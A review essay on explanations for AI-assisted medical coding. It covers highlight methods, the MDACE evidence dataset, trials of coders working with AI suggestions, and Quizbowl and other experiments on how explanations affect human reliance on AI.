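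The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to after-the-fact explanations in general. She argues that if nobody can be sure an explanation is faithful, nobody can know whether to trust the explanation or the model. Wood-Doughty and colleagues answer that researchers can measure how faithful an imitation is, and users can check whether it agrees with the original model on the case at hand. These checks help, but two models can agree on a prediction for different reasons. A linear model might predict I50.21 from the cardiac words that usually appear in that ward's summaries and give the heading little weight.

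There is also little evidence that coders would find the distilled highlights convincing. Wood-Doughty and colleagues reported that 65 of 99 were informative, compared with 48 for DR-CAML, but those ratings came from a program, not a clinician. The program was trained on the physician's 2018 ratings, and its ratings matched the physician's only 67.2% of the time. Once the researchers allowed for the program's uncertainty, the ranges overlapped, at 39 to 59 for the linear models and 34 to 52 for DR-CAML. The 9% from Kim and colleagues is better evidence because certified coders gave the ratings. However, they distilled a different model and changed the training method, so their study is not an exact replication.

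### Records in which coders marked their evidence

Ratings are expensive because researchers have to collect new ones for each new method. Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) published a reusable alternative in *MDACE*, a set of patient records in which professional coders marked the evidence for each code. A program can compare any model's highlights with the coders' marks.

Two teams of two coders marked the evidence for codes in records from MIMIC-III. One team specialized in hospital billing and coded 302 stays. They marked sufficient evidence, so they could stop once a code had enough support, as coders normally do. The other team specialized in billing for doctors' services and coded 52 stays. They marked complete evidence, meaning every passage that supported a code. The hospital team made 3,934 marks and the other team made 5,563, averaging about two words each.

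The coders often marked different words at first. On three trial charts, agreement was 0.53 for the hospital team and 0.24 for the other team, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. After the coders reviewed each other's work, agreement rose to 0.97 and 0.96. Much of the early disagreement arose because the same fact appeared in several places and each coder marked a different occurrence.

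A highlight can therefore differ from the marks in MDACE and still be good evidence. Beckh and colleagues found further signs of this in documents that both teams had coded. The hospital team's sufficient evidence should be part of the other team's complete evidence, but this was true for only 55 of the 331 codes the teams had in common.

Cheng and colleagues noticed that coders also sometimes left out words such as "acute" or "bilateral", for instance by marking only "effusions" in "bilateral pleural effusions". They corrected what they could, but some of these errors probably remain. Highlights should be most useful on such words, because they often separate neighboring codes, but wherever the marks omit them, a model gets full credit for highlighting the noun alone.

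Cheng and colleagues scored each model by comparing its highlighted words with the coders' and calculating an F1 score. In the scores given here, which are out of 100, a matching word counts as correct wherever it appears in the document. CAML scored 28.5 on average over three training runs, but one run did far better than the other two. A more recent attention model scored 47.7.

The best method, supervised attention, scored 56.8. It adds a penalty during training whenever the attention weights differ from the coders' marks. Training on only 181 marked charts improved the highlights and left the accuracy of the codes about the same. Because this training directly rewards the model for highlights that look right to coders, a high score is evidence of plausibility but only weak evidence of faithfulness.

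Even the supervised model often highlighted only part of a phrase. In a sample of 50 pieces of evidence, it got 30 of the 33 single words exactly right but only 3 of the 17 longer phrases. For example, it marked "peptic" where the coder had marked "peptic ulcer disease". That is enough to lead a coder to the right line, but they would still have to read the rest of the line.

### Better highlights without marked training data

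Professional coders take a long time to mark evidence, so in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Maistro and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to train models without these markings. Their method, AttInGrad, multiplies each word's attention weight by how strongly the code's score responds to small changes in that word, so a word ranks high only if both numbers are large. They also trained the models to keep their predictions stable when the input changes slightly, which reduces the influence of irrelevant words.

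Together, these changes produced highlights at least as good as those from supervised attention. The method still needed a few of the coders' marks. Beckh and colleagues point out that the researchers used them to set how important a word must be before the system highlights it.

Beckh and colleagues then examined two of these models, one trained with marked evidence and one without, on 586 pieces of evidence in 61 discharge summaries. The model trained with marked evidence did better. Its highlights shared at least one word with the coders' marks in about 80% of cases, though exact matches were much rarer. Two of the researchers, who had basic medical knowledge, read the highlights that did not overlap with the coders' marks at all and judged that about half meant the same thing as the marks. A coder who uses highlights only to find the right passage may be satisfied with one that is close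 but not exact.

Other highlights would be less helpful. The models sometimes marked a drug as well as a condition, such as "acyclovir" for shingles, but doctors can prescribe a drug for more than one condition. They included "anxiety" in the evidence for a depressive disorder. They also marked repeated mentions of a term, in one case highlighting "hypertension" in four places, and sometimes highlighted only a fragment of a word, such as "pirin" from "aspirin".

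The model trained on marked evidence gave codes an average probability of 0.61 when its highlight matched the coders' exactly and 0.69 when it matched only in part. Coders therefore could not use a code's probability to tell whether to trust the highlight.

These tests covered only codes that belonged to the record. They included 212 cases in which that model had failed to predict the code, because researchers can compute a highlight even for a code the model doesn't suggest. They left out the model's wrong suggestions, since coders had marked no evidence for codes that did not apply. In practice, a coder sees highlights for wrong suggestions but not for missed codes. Comparison with MDACE therefore can't show whether a highlight for a wrong code would help a coder notice the error or persuade the coder to accept the code.

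### Highlights from language models

In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) considered the evidence in MDACE too sparse, because most codes had only one or two marked phrases. They built a new dataset of 150 discharge summaries, more recent than those in MDACE, with about 36 marked phrases each, compared with about 14 in MDACE. The phrases were also longer, at about five words instead of two.

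The researchers then gave language models a note and a code and asked them to extract the passages that supported the code. They call these passages rationales, but they are highlights from the note, not written explanations. Gemini 2 Flash, a Google model, scored 37.3 out of 100 for matching the experts' words, and the freely available Llama 3.3 scored 35.0. Three coding models that used attention, including CAML, scored between 6.5 and 8.8.

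Part of that gap arises because the attention models marked 200 tokens (words or parts of words), and they scored higher when they marked fewer. The gap was still large in a separate test on the 50 most common codes, where one attention model scored 12.0 with 50 tokens and Gemini scored 31.4. Gemini improved further when the researchers added examples marked by experts to its instructions. With five examples, its score for I10, the code for high blood pressure, rose from 32.2 to 66.4.

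Li and colleagues also tested whether the attention highlights were faithful. To measure sufficiency, they kept only the highlighted words and measured how much the model's accuracy fell. To measure comprehensiveness, they removed those words and measured the drop again. If the highlights are faithful, accuracy should fall only a little in the first test and a lot in the second.

One of the models, PLM-ICD, did well on sufficiency. When it was given only the 200 highlighted tokens, or 11–16% of the text, its precision fell by about 10% on the most common codes and 25% on the full set. But removing those tokens reduced its performance less than that of a similar model, LAAT, so PLM-ICD could still predict many codes from the rest of the note. Its highlights contained much of the information needed for its predictions but hardly resembled what experts marked. In the cardiology ward example,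 by contrast, the highlight was convincing but had little to do with the prediction.

Highlights from Gemini, a language model, can't show why the coding model chose a code, because Gemini took no part in the prediction. A language model asked to find support for a wrong code might also highlight a phrase that only seems to support it. The comparison with experts doesn't test for this, because the experts marked evidence only for codes already assigned to the note.

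Li and colleagues trained a smaller model to copy Gemini's highlights and predict codes from them. Its micro F1 was 67.8, close to PLM-ICD's 68.2, but its macro F1 was much lower, at 53.5 compared with 61.1, so the better highlights came with worse predictions for the less common codes. All of these codes were among the 50 most frequent, and the study did not test whether predictions for rare codes would worsen more.

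### Codes with no evidence in the record

*From Documents to Spans* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one language model finds the evidence and assigns the codes. The model first learns from about 200,000 short phrases paired with codes, then from 248 complete documents with marked evidence. For a new note, it writes out a piece of evidence and then the code that follows from it. Its micro F1 for coding on MDACE was 57.2, compared with 54.8 for the best earlier system tested.

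Nearly 99% of the evidence the model wrote appeared word for word in the note. The exceptions were mostly small changes, such as "Astha" for "Asthma" or "ventricular fibrillation" for the abbreviation "vfib", but a display that searches the note for the model's exact words would fail to highlight them. Under the researchers' matching test, 74.5% of the coders' marks or the model's evidence overlapped.

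To collect phrases for training, Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to find the evidence for each of 1.77 million code assignments in MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, or to answer that there was none. It found evidence for 78.2% of the assignments and none for 20.6%, and the rest of its answers were unreadable. The researchers think evidence was missing mainly because hospital coders had worked from the full chart, while the public dataset contains only some of the documents. The language model may also have overlooked some evidence.

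For about a fifth of the codes, even an ideal method might have nothing to highlight in the discharge summary. CAML would highlight a phrase anyway, because some position always has the largest weight. Systems with a cutoff can leave a code without a highlight, but Beckh and colleagues found that this rarely happened for the codes their models predicted. A message that no evidence was found would be more useful to a coder than an unsupported highlight, because the coder could then check the other documents or reject the code.

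Codes without evidence in the text also cause a problem in training, because a model can learn to predict them only from whatever else tends to appear in the same notes, such as a related condition or a ward's heading. The model may then predict some codes correctly without any legitimate evidence to highlight.

Quoted evidence can also show that a code marked as an error is correct. In one outpatient note that Zhang and colleagues used for testing, a patient had sprained a wrist by hitting a pole while playing tennis. The model assigned codes for the sprain, the collision and the sport, and quoted the words that supported each. The other two codes counted as mistakes because the benchmark listed only the sprain, although the note documents both and the coding guidelines allow them.

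### What ratings cannot show

Raters in all of these studies received a code and judged whether a snippet supported it. They were not correcting a model, so they did not have to decide whether to accept the code, choose a better neighboring code or search the chart for missing codes.

A rating also means something different when the code is wrong. Suppose a model suggests 100 codes, of which 80 are right, and two methods each produce 62 convincing highlights. The first method's highlights are convincing for 60 of the 80 right codes and only 2 of the 20 wrong ones, so a coder who looks more closely at every code with a weak highlight would catch 18 of the 20 errors. The second method's highlights are convincing for 62% of right and wrong codes alike, which doesn't help the coder tell them apart. Raters would give both methods the same score. Neither Mullenbach and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues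 reported ratings separately for right and wrong codes, so we can't tell from their results which case applies.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test coders working with their system, or compare its speed and accuracy with those of coders working alone. Both tests require trials in which coders assign codes.

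## Coders working with AI suggestions: the trials

At least five studies since 2021 have measured how coders perform with AI suggestions, and in all five the coders worked faster, more accurately or both. Three of the studies compared suggestions only with unaided coding or with other AI models, so they can't isolate the effect of showing evidence for a suggested code. The other two also tested suggested codes without evidence, but the conditions they compared differed in other ways too.

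### Codes without evidence

*Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports an early test at a hospital in Taiwan. Nine coders took part, and the most experienced supplied the correct answers. Each of the other eight coded ten cases unaided, then five different cases with a list of codes predicted by a model that chose among 14,602 diagnosis codes. They saw no evidence for the predicted codes; the software could highlight the key words for a code, but only on a separate tab for training new coders.

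With the predicted codes, the coders' median F1 score rose from 0.832 to 0.922, while their median time per case hardly changed, from 5 minutes 39 seconds to 5 minutes 43 seconds. The weakest coder gained most, going from 0.652 to 0.892, and the strongest fell from 0.980 to 0.951. The statistical significance of the gain is borderline. Chen and colleagues report a P value below 0.05, but an exact version of their test on the eight coders' averages gives 0.055. The coders also worked on different cases with and without the predicted codes, so the aided cases may have been easier.

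Chen and colleagues suggest that the coders saved no time because the tool was new to them and the cases were simple. The coders said a case normally took them 20 to 40 minutes. Another possible reason, noted earlier, is that a coder who receives only a code still has to find the evidence for it in the record.

### Easy-ICD and the length of the note

Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, found that a tool called Easy-ICD saved coders a lot of time, but only on longer notes. The tool suggests five to seven codes for each note. Most suggestions come from a language model trained on Swedish hospital records, and the rest come from matching the note's wording against the code descriptions. The model chooses among 415 codes, all from the chapter on digestive diseases.

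Fifteen coders in Sweden and Norway completed the trial online, 11 of them with more than five years' experience. Each coded ten longer notes, averaging 307 words, and then ten shorter ones, averaging 166 words, for 300 coded notes in all. Nine coders (group 1) worked unaided on the longer notes and used the tool on the shorter ones. The other six (group 2) did the reverse.

| Notes | Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
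|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | Median time | 270 seconds (group 1) | 121.5 seconds (group 2) |
| Longer | Correct | 56 of 90 (62%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Shorter | Median time | 101.5 seconds (group 2) | 119 seconds (group 1) |
| Shorter | Correct | 36 of 60 (60%) | 63 of 90 (70%) |

Chomutare and colleagues report a 46% reduction in median time on the longer notes. They estimated the typical difference between aided and unaided notes at 123 seconds and divided it by 270 seconds. The medians themselves differ by 55%. On the shorter notes, coders were slightly slower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant.

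Neither gain in accuracy was statistically significant. With so few notes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. For the longer notes, the 95% confidence interval runs from accuracy 11 percentage points worse with the tool to almost 20 points better.

The time saving is also less certain than it looks, because each comparison is between different people. The notes were in Swedish, and six of the nine coders in group 1 were Norwegian, compared with one of the six in group 2. Most Norwegian coders can read Swedish, but probably not as fast as Swedes. If group 1 was slower for this reason, the trial overstated the tool's benefit on the longer notes and understated it on the shorter ones. The four medians are consistent with the tool saving 27% of the time on all notes, if group 1 takes 1.6 times as long as group 2. They are equally consistent with the explanation Chomutare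 and colleagues favor, that the tool helps mainly with longer notes.

The trial report describes only suggested codes, so it is unclear whether these coders also saw evidence for them. But the published trial plan, *Improving Quality of ICD-10 (International Statistical Classification of Diseases, Tenth Revision) Coding* (Chomutare, Lamproudis and colleagues, 2024), lists a "color-coded visualization to explain the suggestions" as part of the screen. Even if the coders had this display, the trial can't show its effect, because no group used the suggestions without it.

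The plan also included an analysis of how often coders adopted wrong suggestions and how those suggestions affected their performance. The trial report doesn't contain this analysis, although the software logged whether coders accepted, changed or ignored each suggestion. Researchers could still use those logs to estimate over-reliance in medical coding.

### Highlights from the weakest model

The largest of the five studies was a 13-week randomized trial at a medical center in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, in late 2024 (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*). Eleven certified coders enrolled. One, who was close to retirement, withdrew because they did not want to use the AI interface. The other ten averaged 12 years' experience. A weekly schedule rotated each coder through manual coding and three AI models, and the coders did not know which model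 they were using. They coded 10,688 discharge summaries during routine work.

The oldest type of model in the trial was a hierarchical attention network (HAN), which weights words and sentences much as CAML weights phrases. The other two, PubMedGPT-2 and BioMistral, are language models that write out the codes. Dai and colleagues mention highlighted key terms only for HAN. An earlier paper on the same interface, *Evaluating a Natural Language Processing–Driven, AI-Assisted International Classification of Diseases, 10th Revision* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), shows that the highlights appear when the coder presses a button. Suggested codes appear in a checklist, each with a confidence score.

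| Model | Highlights mentioned | Model's F1 on trial records | Time saved over manual coding | Coder satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAN | Yes | 0.22 | Least | Lowest |
| PubMedGPT-2 | No | 0.53 | Most | Middle |
| BioMistral | No | 0.75 | Middle | Highest |

Coders were significantly faster with each of the three models than without AI. In 1,947 responses to a survey that appeared at random during work, their satisfaction followed the models' accuracy rather than the time saved. Coders with less than ten years' experience were less satisfied than those with more, which the researchers had not expected.

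HAN, the model with highlights, did worst on both time and satisfaction, but little can be concluded about highlights from this because HAN was also by far the least accurate. Only about a third of its suggestions were right, and it missed five out of six correct codes. Good highlights could not have made up for that, and coders may not have pressed the button often.

The time saving is surprising for such a poor model, and part of it may come from the timing of the trial. Coders used AI for 37% of summaries in October and 91% in December, so a large share of the manual cases came from the first month. Changes in staffing or workload over those months could have made the AI cases look faster. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe their times as operational effects, not fully isolated causal estimates.

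They also conclude that accuracy did not drop with AI help. But the article gives accuracy scores only for the models and does not compare the coders' finished work across the four conditions, so a coder who quickly accepted wrong codes would look efficient in this trial.

### Explanations in a bundle

CliniCoCo, the system from China mentioned earlier, comes with several kinds of explanation. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimising the paradigms of human AI collaborative clinical coding*, tested it with nine coders at a hospital in Jiangsu province. The coders ranged from interns to seniors with more than five years' experience. All nine coded the same ten records, but each used only one of three versions of the software:

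- The full version showed suggested codes, a heatmap of the words that supported each one, and similar past cases with their codes. A slider let the coder set how confident the model had to be before it suggested a code.
- The simplified version showed only the suggested codes.
- The manual version showed only the record.

Coders with either AI version took about 10 to 12 minutes per case, 30–40% less than those without AI. They also had higher precision and recall. Both were highest with the full version, and seniors who used it reached 0.95 on each. Coders took slightly longer with the full version than with the simplified one, perhaps because they spent time on the extra functions.

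This is close to a test with and without explanations, and the result favors explanations for accuracy but not for speed. But the nine coders were split among three versions, an average of three each, so one unusually careful senior coder could account for much of the difference.

The full version also added a heatmap, similar past cases and a slider all at once. Any of the three could have helped coders do better, and the slider is not an explanation. In interviews, the coders approved of the similar cases, especially for beginners, and liked to set the slider lower to see more codes. Gao and colleagues report no comments on the heatmap. They also describe the simplified version as lacking the collaborative methods from every stage of the system, including some used to train the model. If so, its suggestions may have been less accurate too.

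The errors examined in the study were mostly introduced by the researchers, not made by the model. Chinese doctors attach a short list of diagnoses to each record, and the researchers had altered these lists so that some entries were vague, wrong or missing. Coders with the full version corrected these entries far more often than coders without AI, particularly the missing ones. That is useful in practice, but it doesn't measure how well coders recover from the model's errors.

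Interns who used the full version did worse than the model would have done alone, so they must have rejected some of its correct codes, added wrong codes of their own, or both. More experienced coders did better than the model. The explanations evidently did not give the interns the knowledge they needed to judge which suggestions to rely on.

### Evidence for each part of a code

*MKE-Coder* (2025) comes closest to testing the effect of evidence, because the same coders worked with evidence, with suggested codes alone and with no help. The system finds candidate codes for each diagnosis the doctor has listed. It splits each code into parts, which can include a cause, a site in the body, a type of tissue change and a clinical manifestation, and searches the record for sentences that support each part. A second model discards weak evidence, and a third checks whether the remaining sentences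 fully support the code.

In one example, the correct code is for an abscess of a gland near the vaginal opening, caused by gonorrhea. One sentence from the record supports the site and the manifestation by describing a painful lump and a preliminary diagnosis of an abscess. Another supports the cause by reporting that a laboratory test of the pus found gonorrhea. A highlight on "abscess" alone would fit several neighboring codes, but the two sentences together identify the right one.

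The researchers chose 100 records from 22 hospital departments. Two advanced coders, with more than five years' experience, decided the correct codes. Two novices, with less than two years' experience, and two intermediate coders, with two to five years, then coded the records under three conditions:

- with MKE-Coder's suggestions and its evidence
- with suggestions alone from another model, MSMN, which recognizes many synonyms for each code
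- without AI

The coders waited three weeks between conditions so that they would forget the records. The table shows the average improvement when coders used MKE-Coder.

| Coders | Accuracy, compared with MSMN | Accuracy, compared with no AI | Speed, compared with MSMN | Speed, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +6.66% | +8.65% | +26.02% | +34.15% |
| Intermediate | +3.30% | +3.35% | +33.00% | +37.38% |

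Subtracting one comparison from the other shows that nearly all the improvement came from the switch to MKE-Coder. MSMN's suggestions, which were bare codes, raised the novices' accuracy by about 2% and the intermediate coders' by almost nothing. They made coding only about 3–11% faster, depending on the coders' experience and on how the researchers calculated speed.

This pattern fits the argument for evidence, as does Chen and colleagues' finding that coders saved no time with bare codes. Gao and colleagues' result doesn't fit, because their coders saved at least 30% of their time with bare codes, and adding explanations didn't increase the saving.

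The length of the records might explain the disagreement. Full records in the MKE-Coder test set averaged about 82,000 Chinese words, while those in the dataset that Gao and colleagues used averaged about 725. Finding the evidence for a code in 725 words is quick even without a heatmap, but in 82,000 words it could take most of the coder's time. This fits the earlier prediction about long records, though the comparison supports it only weakly because both studies were so small.

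### Why the evidence gets no clean credit

The coders who saw evidence also had more accurate suggestions. *MKE-Coder* reports 74.3% accuracy for its own system and 68.5% for MSMN on the full test set. A coder who accepted every suggestion without looking at the evidence would therefore have gained almost six percentage points in accuracy by switching from MSMN to *MKE-Coder*. The novices gained 6.66% and the intermediate coders 3.30%, so the more accurate model could account for most or all of their improvement.

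The real gap between the systems may have been wider. MSMN reached 68.5% when the researchers gave it the passages that MKE-Coder had found, but the account of the trial doesn't specify which input MSMN used there. With only the discharge summary, the models the researchers compared did about 15% worse on average. MSMN was also much weaker on rare codes, with a macro F1 of 31% compared with 73% for MKE-Coder. Coders take longer to look up rare codes, so better suggestions for them could save time as well as prevent errors.

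MSMN did slightly better than MKE-Coder on one measure, though, with 94.6% compared with 92.7% when the researchers scored each system's top five suggestions. If coders picked from a list of five, MSMN's lists were about as good as MKE-Coder's, and the coders may have needed evidence to choose well from them. But the study doesn't report how many suggestions the coders saw.

The time saving is harder to explain by accuracy alone. MSMN's suggestions, 68.5% of them right, made coders at most 11% faster. If the saving grows in proportion to accuracy, six more correct codes per hundred would add about 1%. Even 20 more would add only about 4%, while the coders who switched to MKE-Coder became 26–33% faster. Evidence is a likelier cause of such a large difference. The saving might not be proportional, though, because coders may check much less carefully once a system seems good enough.

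There were also only two coders at each level, and the researchers report no significance tests. Each coder worked in all three conditions, so a fast coder would not distort the comparison, but the order of the conditions could. The coders saw the same 100 records three times and probably remembered some of the difficult ones, even after three weeks. This practice would have made MKE-Coder look better if they used it last, and hidden part of its benefit if they used it first. The researchers don't state whether the order varied.

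Even a perfect comparison of these two systems could not show how much the coders gained from reading the evidence, because MKE-Coder also uses that evidence to make its predictions. When the researchers removed the search for evidence and gave the model only discharge summaries, its accuracy fell from 74.3% to 65.3%. So the search helps coders by improving the suggestions, even if nobody reads the evidence. The researchers could have measured the effect of reading it by running MKE-Coder with the evidence hidden from the screen.

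### More tolerance of mistakes

The coders said that evidence made them more tolerant of the system's mistakes because they could see why it had gone wrong. *MKE-Coder* presents this as an advantage, but whether it is one depends on what the coders do when they come across a mistake.

Tolerance of errors is useful if it keeps a coder from giving up on a system that is right three times out of four. A coder who sees a baffling error may start to dismiss good suggestions. If the evidence shows that the model relied on an old entry in the patient's medical history, the coder can correct that code, watch for the same problem in later cases and keep using the model's other suggestions.

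But tolerance is harmful if coders are more likely to accept a mistake when it is easy to understand. The study would not show this, because it reports only average accuracy, which can stay the same while coders correct fewer of the model's errors.

The coders' ratings of the evidence give some reason for concern. The two intermediate coders rated almost half of the evidence as fully supporting the suggested code, nearly half as partly supporting it, and only 3.84% as unable to support it. If the system was about as accurate on these records as on the full test set, roughly 26% of its suggested codes were wrong, and most of those must have come with evidence that the coders considered at least partly supportive.

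A grade of "partly supported" could be a useful warning to the coder. If the evidence confirms an abscess but not gonorrhea, the coder knows to look for the test result. A wrong code that appears fully supported is more dangerous, because the coder may skip the rest of the record. The researchers did not report the grades separately for right and wrong codes, so it is unknown how many wrong codes appeared fully supported.

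The remark about tolerance also expresses the attitude of only a handful of people, so it is about trust. To measure reliance, a study would have to count how many wrong codes the same coders accepted with and without the evidence.

### A trial that changes only the evidence

No medical coding trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the explanation while keeping the suggestions the same. Recent work on evidence for codes, including work by Beckh and colleagues, has compared highlights with the passages that experts marked but has not measured what coders do with the highlights.

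A hospital could run such a test by adapting the Kaohsiung trial's weekly rotation, using a single model throughout and enabling the highlight button only in some weeks. Each coder's work with the button could then be compared with their own work without it, and both conditions would run in every month.

The trial would need far more scored work than most of these studies had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75%, it would need more than 1,250 or so suggested codes per condition, because codes from the same coder or record tend to resemble each other. Chomutare and colleagues had between 60 and 90 notes per condition. The Kaohsiung coders could produce enough codes in a few weeks of normal work, but other experts would have to code the same records independently to establish the correct codes.

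Recruiting coders is another obstacle. Chomutare and colleagues invited more than 100, and only 17 enrolled. They heard that some coders feared AI would take their jobs, and project staff thought others saw the study as a test of their own performance. Running the trial as part of routine work, as in Kaohsiung, would avoid part of this problem, but coders might then have more reason to worry about how managers will use the results.

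## Trivia experts and novices with highlighted evidence: the Quizbowl experiment

An earlier experiment with the trivia game Quizbowl came closer than the coding trials to isolating the effect of evidence. In *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019) switched three kinds of explanation on and off separately and tested them on both experts and novices. Quizbowl has a label set as large as those in many professional tasks.

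### A game with about 25,000 answers

A Quizbowl question is a paragraph of clues that all point to one answer, such as a person, a place or a book. Players see or hear it one word at a time, with the hardest clues first. Anyone can "buzz" at any word to stop the question and answer it. A right answer earns ten points and a wrong one loses five.

*Quizbowl* (Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues, 2019) gives an example question that starts with an obscure fact about the man who wrote an opera's words and ends by asking for the Mozart opera named after "an enchanted woodwind instrument". An opera expert might recognize *The Magic Flute* from the first sentence, and almost anyone could by the last. On a popular practice website, the average player buzzed after 65% of the question and was right about 60% of the time.

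A player whose answer has probability p of being right gains 10p − 5(1 − p) points on average by buzzing, which is positive when p is above one third. Waiting for more clues raises p, but an opponent may answer first.

Rodriguez and colleagues treat the game as a classification task in which each label is a Wikipedia page. Their training questions have about 25,000 different answers. Each question has only one right answer, so the task is not multi-label classification.

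### Three displays from one search engine

Feng and Boyd-Graber paired each player with a program built on ElasticSearch, a text search engine. The program compares the words shown so far with Wikipedia pages and old Quizbowl questions, giving more weight to rare words. It finds the best-matching document and guesses the answer linked to it. It repeats the search after every four words of the question.

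The screen could show three kinds of help:

- The guess list, the game's version of a suggestion list, shows the top ten answers with their scores. The scores measure how well the documents match and are not probabilities, but a large gap between the first two usually means that the top guess is safe.
- The evidence panel shows short passages from the documents that best support the top guess.
- Highlights mark the words in the question that also matter in those documents. If the evidence panel is on, the same words stand out there too.

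The program guesses by matching words, so the passages and highlights show what the guess was based on. This makes them more faithful than the attention highlights in medical coding.

### Eight combinations

Each of the three displays could be on or off, which gave eight combinations, including one with no help. For each question, the software chose a combination at random, favoring those the player had seen less often. Each player's results could therefore be compared with and without a given display.

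The researchers collected 160 new questions. They recruited 40 Quizbowl enthusiasts from an online forum and 40 novices from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. After they removed players who had answered very few questions, 30 experts with 1,983 answers and 30 novices with 600 answers remained. Seven experts answered all 160 questions and so supplied more than half of the expert answers.

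The experts competed against each other in real time, while the novices played alone, so some of the differences between the groups may come from competition rather than expertise.

The design also mixes the effect of an explanation with the effect of the prediction. When the guess list was off, players didn't see the program's ranked answers, but the evidence panel could still reveal the top guess, since its heading on a sample screen reads "for Congo River". A player who did better with evidence than with no help may have benefited from the passage, from learning the guess, or from both.

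### Highlights for experts, passages for novices

A player's result on a question depends on much more than the display, so Feng and Boyd-Graber fitted a linear model to each group's answers. In simplified form:

chance of a right answer = baseline + display + player's skill + question's ease + buzz position

For experts, the model also allowed for the number of active players and the accuracy of the best one. Each combination of displays had its own coefficient, a number that measures how much it raised or lowered the chance of a right answer. The extra effect of showing two displays together is then:

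extra effect = coefficient for both − coefficient for the first alone − coefficient for the second alone

Highlights were the most helpful single display for experts, and combining them with the evidence panel helped more than expected from their separate effects. For novices, the evidence panel was the most helpful single display, and adding highlights to it gave no extra benefit. Combining the guess list with the evidence panel helped novices less than expected from their separate effects.

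Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest that experts know when they can safely look away from the question and can quickly tell whether a passage is relevant. Novices may have had too much to read at once. Highlights appear in the question itself, so players don't have to look away to see them.

The ranking for novices is uncertain. Their 600 answers come to about 75 per combination, so a simple comparison of two combinations has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The margin for experts is about 9 points. Adjusting for players and questions could narrow these margins, but the novice model estimates nearly 200 coefficients from the 600 answers.

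### Early answers from novices

Without help, novices buzzed much later than experts. With the displays, they buzzed at about the same point as experts but were right less often. Highlights had the largest effect on how early both groups answered. Experts also gave more correct answers early in the question, without becoming much more willing to take risks.

Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the program too much and could not tell its good guesses from its bad ones. Their evidence for this is indirect, because they did not report how often each group accepted a wrong guess. Novices had no opponents to beat, so answering early gained them no points. Some may have submitted the first plausible answer to finish a paid task sooner.

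### One passage that convinced players and one that didn't

The answer to one question was *Civil Disobedience*, an essay by Henry David Thoreau. The clue described an author who refused to pay a poll tax that supported the Mexican-American War. The evidence panel showed a passage about Thoreau refusing to pay his poll tax and spending a night in jail, with "refused", "poll tax" and "Mexican-American War" highlighted in both the clue and the passage.

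Twelve experts answered this question, and eight were right. The three who had the evidence all answered correctly before the halfway point. Nobody without it gave a correct answer until 72% of the question had appeared. The passage in the example names Thoreau but not the essay, so a player still had to know what Thoreau wrote. This may be one reason experts can get more out of a passage than novices.

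In another question, the clue mentioned a man whose book first appeared with Andreas Osiander's preface *Ad Lectorem*. The program correctly guessed Copernicus. Its evidence included the words "the Ad Lectorem preface to Copernicus's book was not actually by him". This supports the guess, because the clue also attributes the preface to someone else. But three experts who saw the passage rejected Copernicus and gave other answers before the halfway point.

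Feng and Boyd-Graber think the "not" confused them. A hurried reader could take it to mean that the passage contradicts the guess. As in the earlier pneumonia example, the reader has to understand the whole sentence, and a player racing an opponent has little time for that.

### Limits of the 2019 experiment

The program was simple enough that its explanations closely matched how it worked. Explanations of neural networks are usually approximations, so they may be less useful or more misleading.

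Each display also had a fixed place on the screen, so players may have noticed highlights more than the other displays because they were already looking at the question. The researchers did not track eye movements, so they can't tell whether a player who improved with a display had read it.

Trivia also differs from professional work. A Quizbowl player relies mostly on memory and has eight seconds to enter an answer after buzzing, while a medical coder has several minutes and can search the record.

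### Choosing explanations for each player

In *Learning to Explain Selectively*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022) studied the game again with 20 experts and 20 crowdworkers. This time the program always showed its top guess, which fixed the main problem with the first design. The program was now a neural network, and it could also show advice on whether to buzz, called "autopilot".

For some players, a second program chose which explanations to show on each question. It tried different combinations and gradually favored those that worked for that player. The researchers scored players by "expected wins", which gives more credit for earlier correct answers. A correct answer was worth 0.3 points halfway through a question and 0.05 at the end.

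Experts scored higher with selected explanations than with all of them, and higher than the AI alone. Crowdworkers who saw the AI's guess without explanations did much worse than the AI. With selected explanations they did about as well as the AI, and only slightly better than with all the explanations. So explanations can help novices even when the prediction stays the same, although each of the five conditions had only about four crowdworkers. Experts were never shown the guess alone, so we can't tell how much the explanations added to their scores.

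After about 60 questions, the selecting program also reached the same order of usefulness for experts as the 2019 experiment: highlights in the question, then evidence passages, then alternative guesses. At first it favored the alternatives, perhaps because they are the easiest to understand. A short trial might therefore underestimate how useful highlights are, because users need time to learn how to use them.

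### Highlights and wrong answers

Later experiments measured over-reliance more directly. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers checked factual claims, and those who read a language model's explanations relied on them too much when the explanations were wrong.

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested highlights on 63 students, who had up to two minutes to decide whether a language model's answer to a math or reading question was right. One group saw answers with colored highlights that linked facts in the answer to facts in the question, and the other saw the same answers without highlights.

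| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Students right when the model was right | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Students right when the model was wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Highlights made the students faster and more willing to accept the model's answers, including wrong ones. Their accuracy rose 5.7 percentage points when the model was right and fell 17.4 points when it was wrong. At these rates, highlights improve overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time, and even then students catch fewer of its mistakes.

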